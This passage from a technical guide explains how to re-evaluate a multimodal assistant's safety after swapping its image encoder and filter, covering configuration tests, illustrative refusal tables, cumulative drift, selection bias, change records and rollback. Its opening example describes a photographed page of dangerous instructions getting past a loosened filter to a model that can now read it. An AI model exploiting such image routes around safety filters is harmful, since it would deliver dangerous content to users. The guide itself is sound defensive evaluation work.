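
The company can use the same four configurations if it replaces its image filter along with the encoder. Suppose the old filter blocks nearly every photographed page of text, which annoys users, while the new one lets most pages through, and only the new encoder can resolve small print. If the company replaces only the encoder, the filter blocks a photographed page of dangerous instructions. If it replaces only the filter, the page gets through but the language model can't read it. If it replaces both, the page gets through and the model can read it.

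The invented results below count a block by the filter as a refusal.

| Encoder | Filter | Borderline requests refused (of 500) | Severe-harm failures (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 470 | 0 |
| New | Old | 462 | 0 |
| Old | New | 466 | 0 |
| New | New | 440 | 4 |

The system refuses 8 fewer borderline requests with the new encoder alone and 4 fewer with the new filter alone. If the effects added up, the system with both would refuse 458, but it refuses 440. The company should also look at individual requests, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues did. If the first three configurations all refuse the same 455 requests and the fourth answers 21 of them, those 21 replies and the four severe-harm failures are the ones to read first, because no test of a single change would have revealed them.

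This plan works as described only if each filter can run with either encoder, for instance because it takes the image itself as input. A filter trained on the new encoder's features can't use the old encoder's features without retraining or a mapping between the two. Either fix would make the filter in the third configuration slightly different, so the company should treat that row as approximate.

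Users will get the last configuration, so it needs the complete set of tests. Testing the middle two helps explain a failure and prepares the company for a partial rollback. If it withdraws the new filter after release but keeps the new encoder, it will be running the second configuration, and it should know beforehand whether that is safe. Three changes produce eight configurations, and five produce 32. A company that can't test them all should test the one it will release and any it might fall back on.

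### Changes that follow one another

Small losses can also build up over several releases. If the company allows each swap to lower the refusal rate by up to 2 percentage points, five approved swaps could reduce it from 94% to 84%. The company should therefore compare each new system with the one that passed the original evaluation, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

The risk of a mistaken approval grows in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one accident over several rounds is at most the sum of the chances in each round, even if the rounds aren't independent. If each approval has at most a 5% chance of letting through a system that is worse by the full margin, the chance of this happening at least once in four approvals could be as high as 20%.

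Using the same test requests to choose an encoder and to approve it can overstate its refusal rate. Suppose the company tries five encoders that all have a true refusal rate of 94%, and picks the one that scores best on its 500 borderline requests. If the five systems' errors are independent, the winner's measured rate will be about 1.2 points too high, which is more than half of the 2-point margin. The company should choose the encoder on one set of requests and approve it on a separate set.

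### The change record

Every item below goes into the record before release, so that the next person to change the system can tell which results were kept and why. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes.

| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Versions and hashes | Encoder, connector, stitching layer, language model, filters and their thresholds, system prompt, numeric precision |
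| Preprocessing | Resizing, cropping and colour scaling; number of vectors per picture |
| Alignment set | Source, size, share of each type of image, hash of the file list |
| Matching error | Average and largest patch error on held-out images, by type of image; the error for each test request |
| Flips | Old and new reply to every request, refusals lost and gained, flips between two runs of the old system, version of the judge |
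| Results kept | Each old result still in use, the reason it stands, and what would invalidate it |
| Rollback | Conditions for going back, who decides, the saved configuration, date of the last trial |

An entry for a kept result can be short, such as "We kept the text-only refusal rate from March because the language model, system prompt and text filter have the same hashes as in March. The result is invalid if any of them changes." Anyone can check that reason in a minute. If the entry only said "not affected by the update", they would have to repeat the analysis.

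The judge needs a version number because changing the judge can produce flips even if the model stays the same. Pu and colleagues recommend that when an evaluator changes, the developer retest common versions of the system under both the old and new evaluators. If the company has saved the replies, it only has to score them again.

The company should set the conditions for rollback before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. It might roll back after a single confirmed answer to a severe-harm request, or if the share of images its detector flags as unusual doubles within a week. It also has to save the old encoder, connector, filter and thresholds as a set, because restoring the encoder alone would create another untested combination. Pu and colleagues advise repeating rollback tests after an update and separately recording effects that a rollback can't reverse,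 such as harmful answers users have already received.

Stored features are easy to forget in a rollback. If the assistant saves the feature vectors of users' photographs to avoid processing them twice, the vectors saved since the swap will be in the new encoder's coordinates and would be noise to the old connector. The company has to delete those vectors and recompute them with the old encoder.
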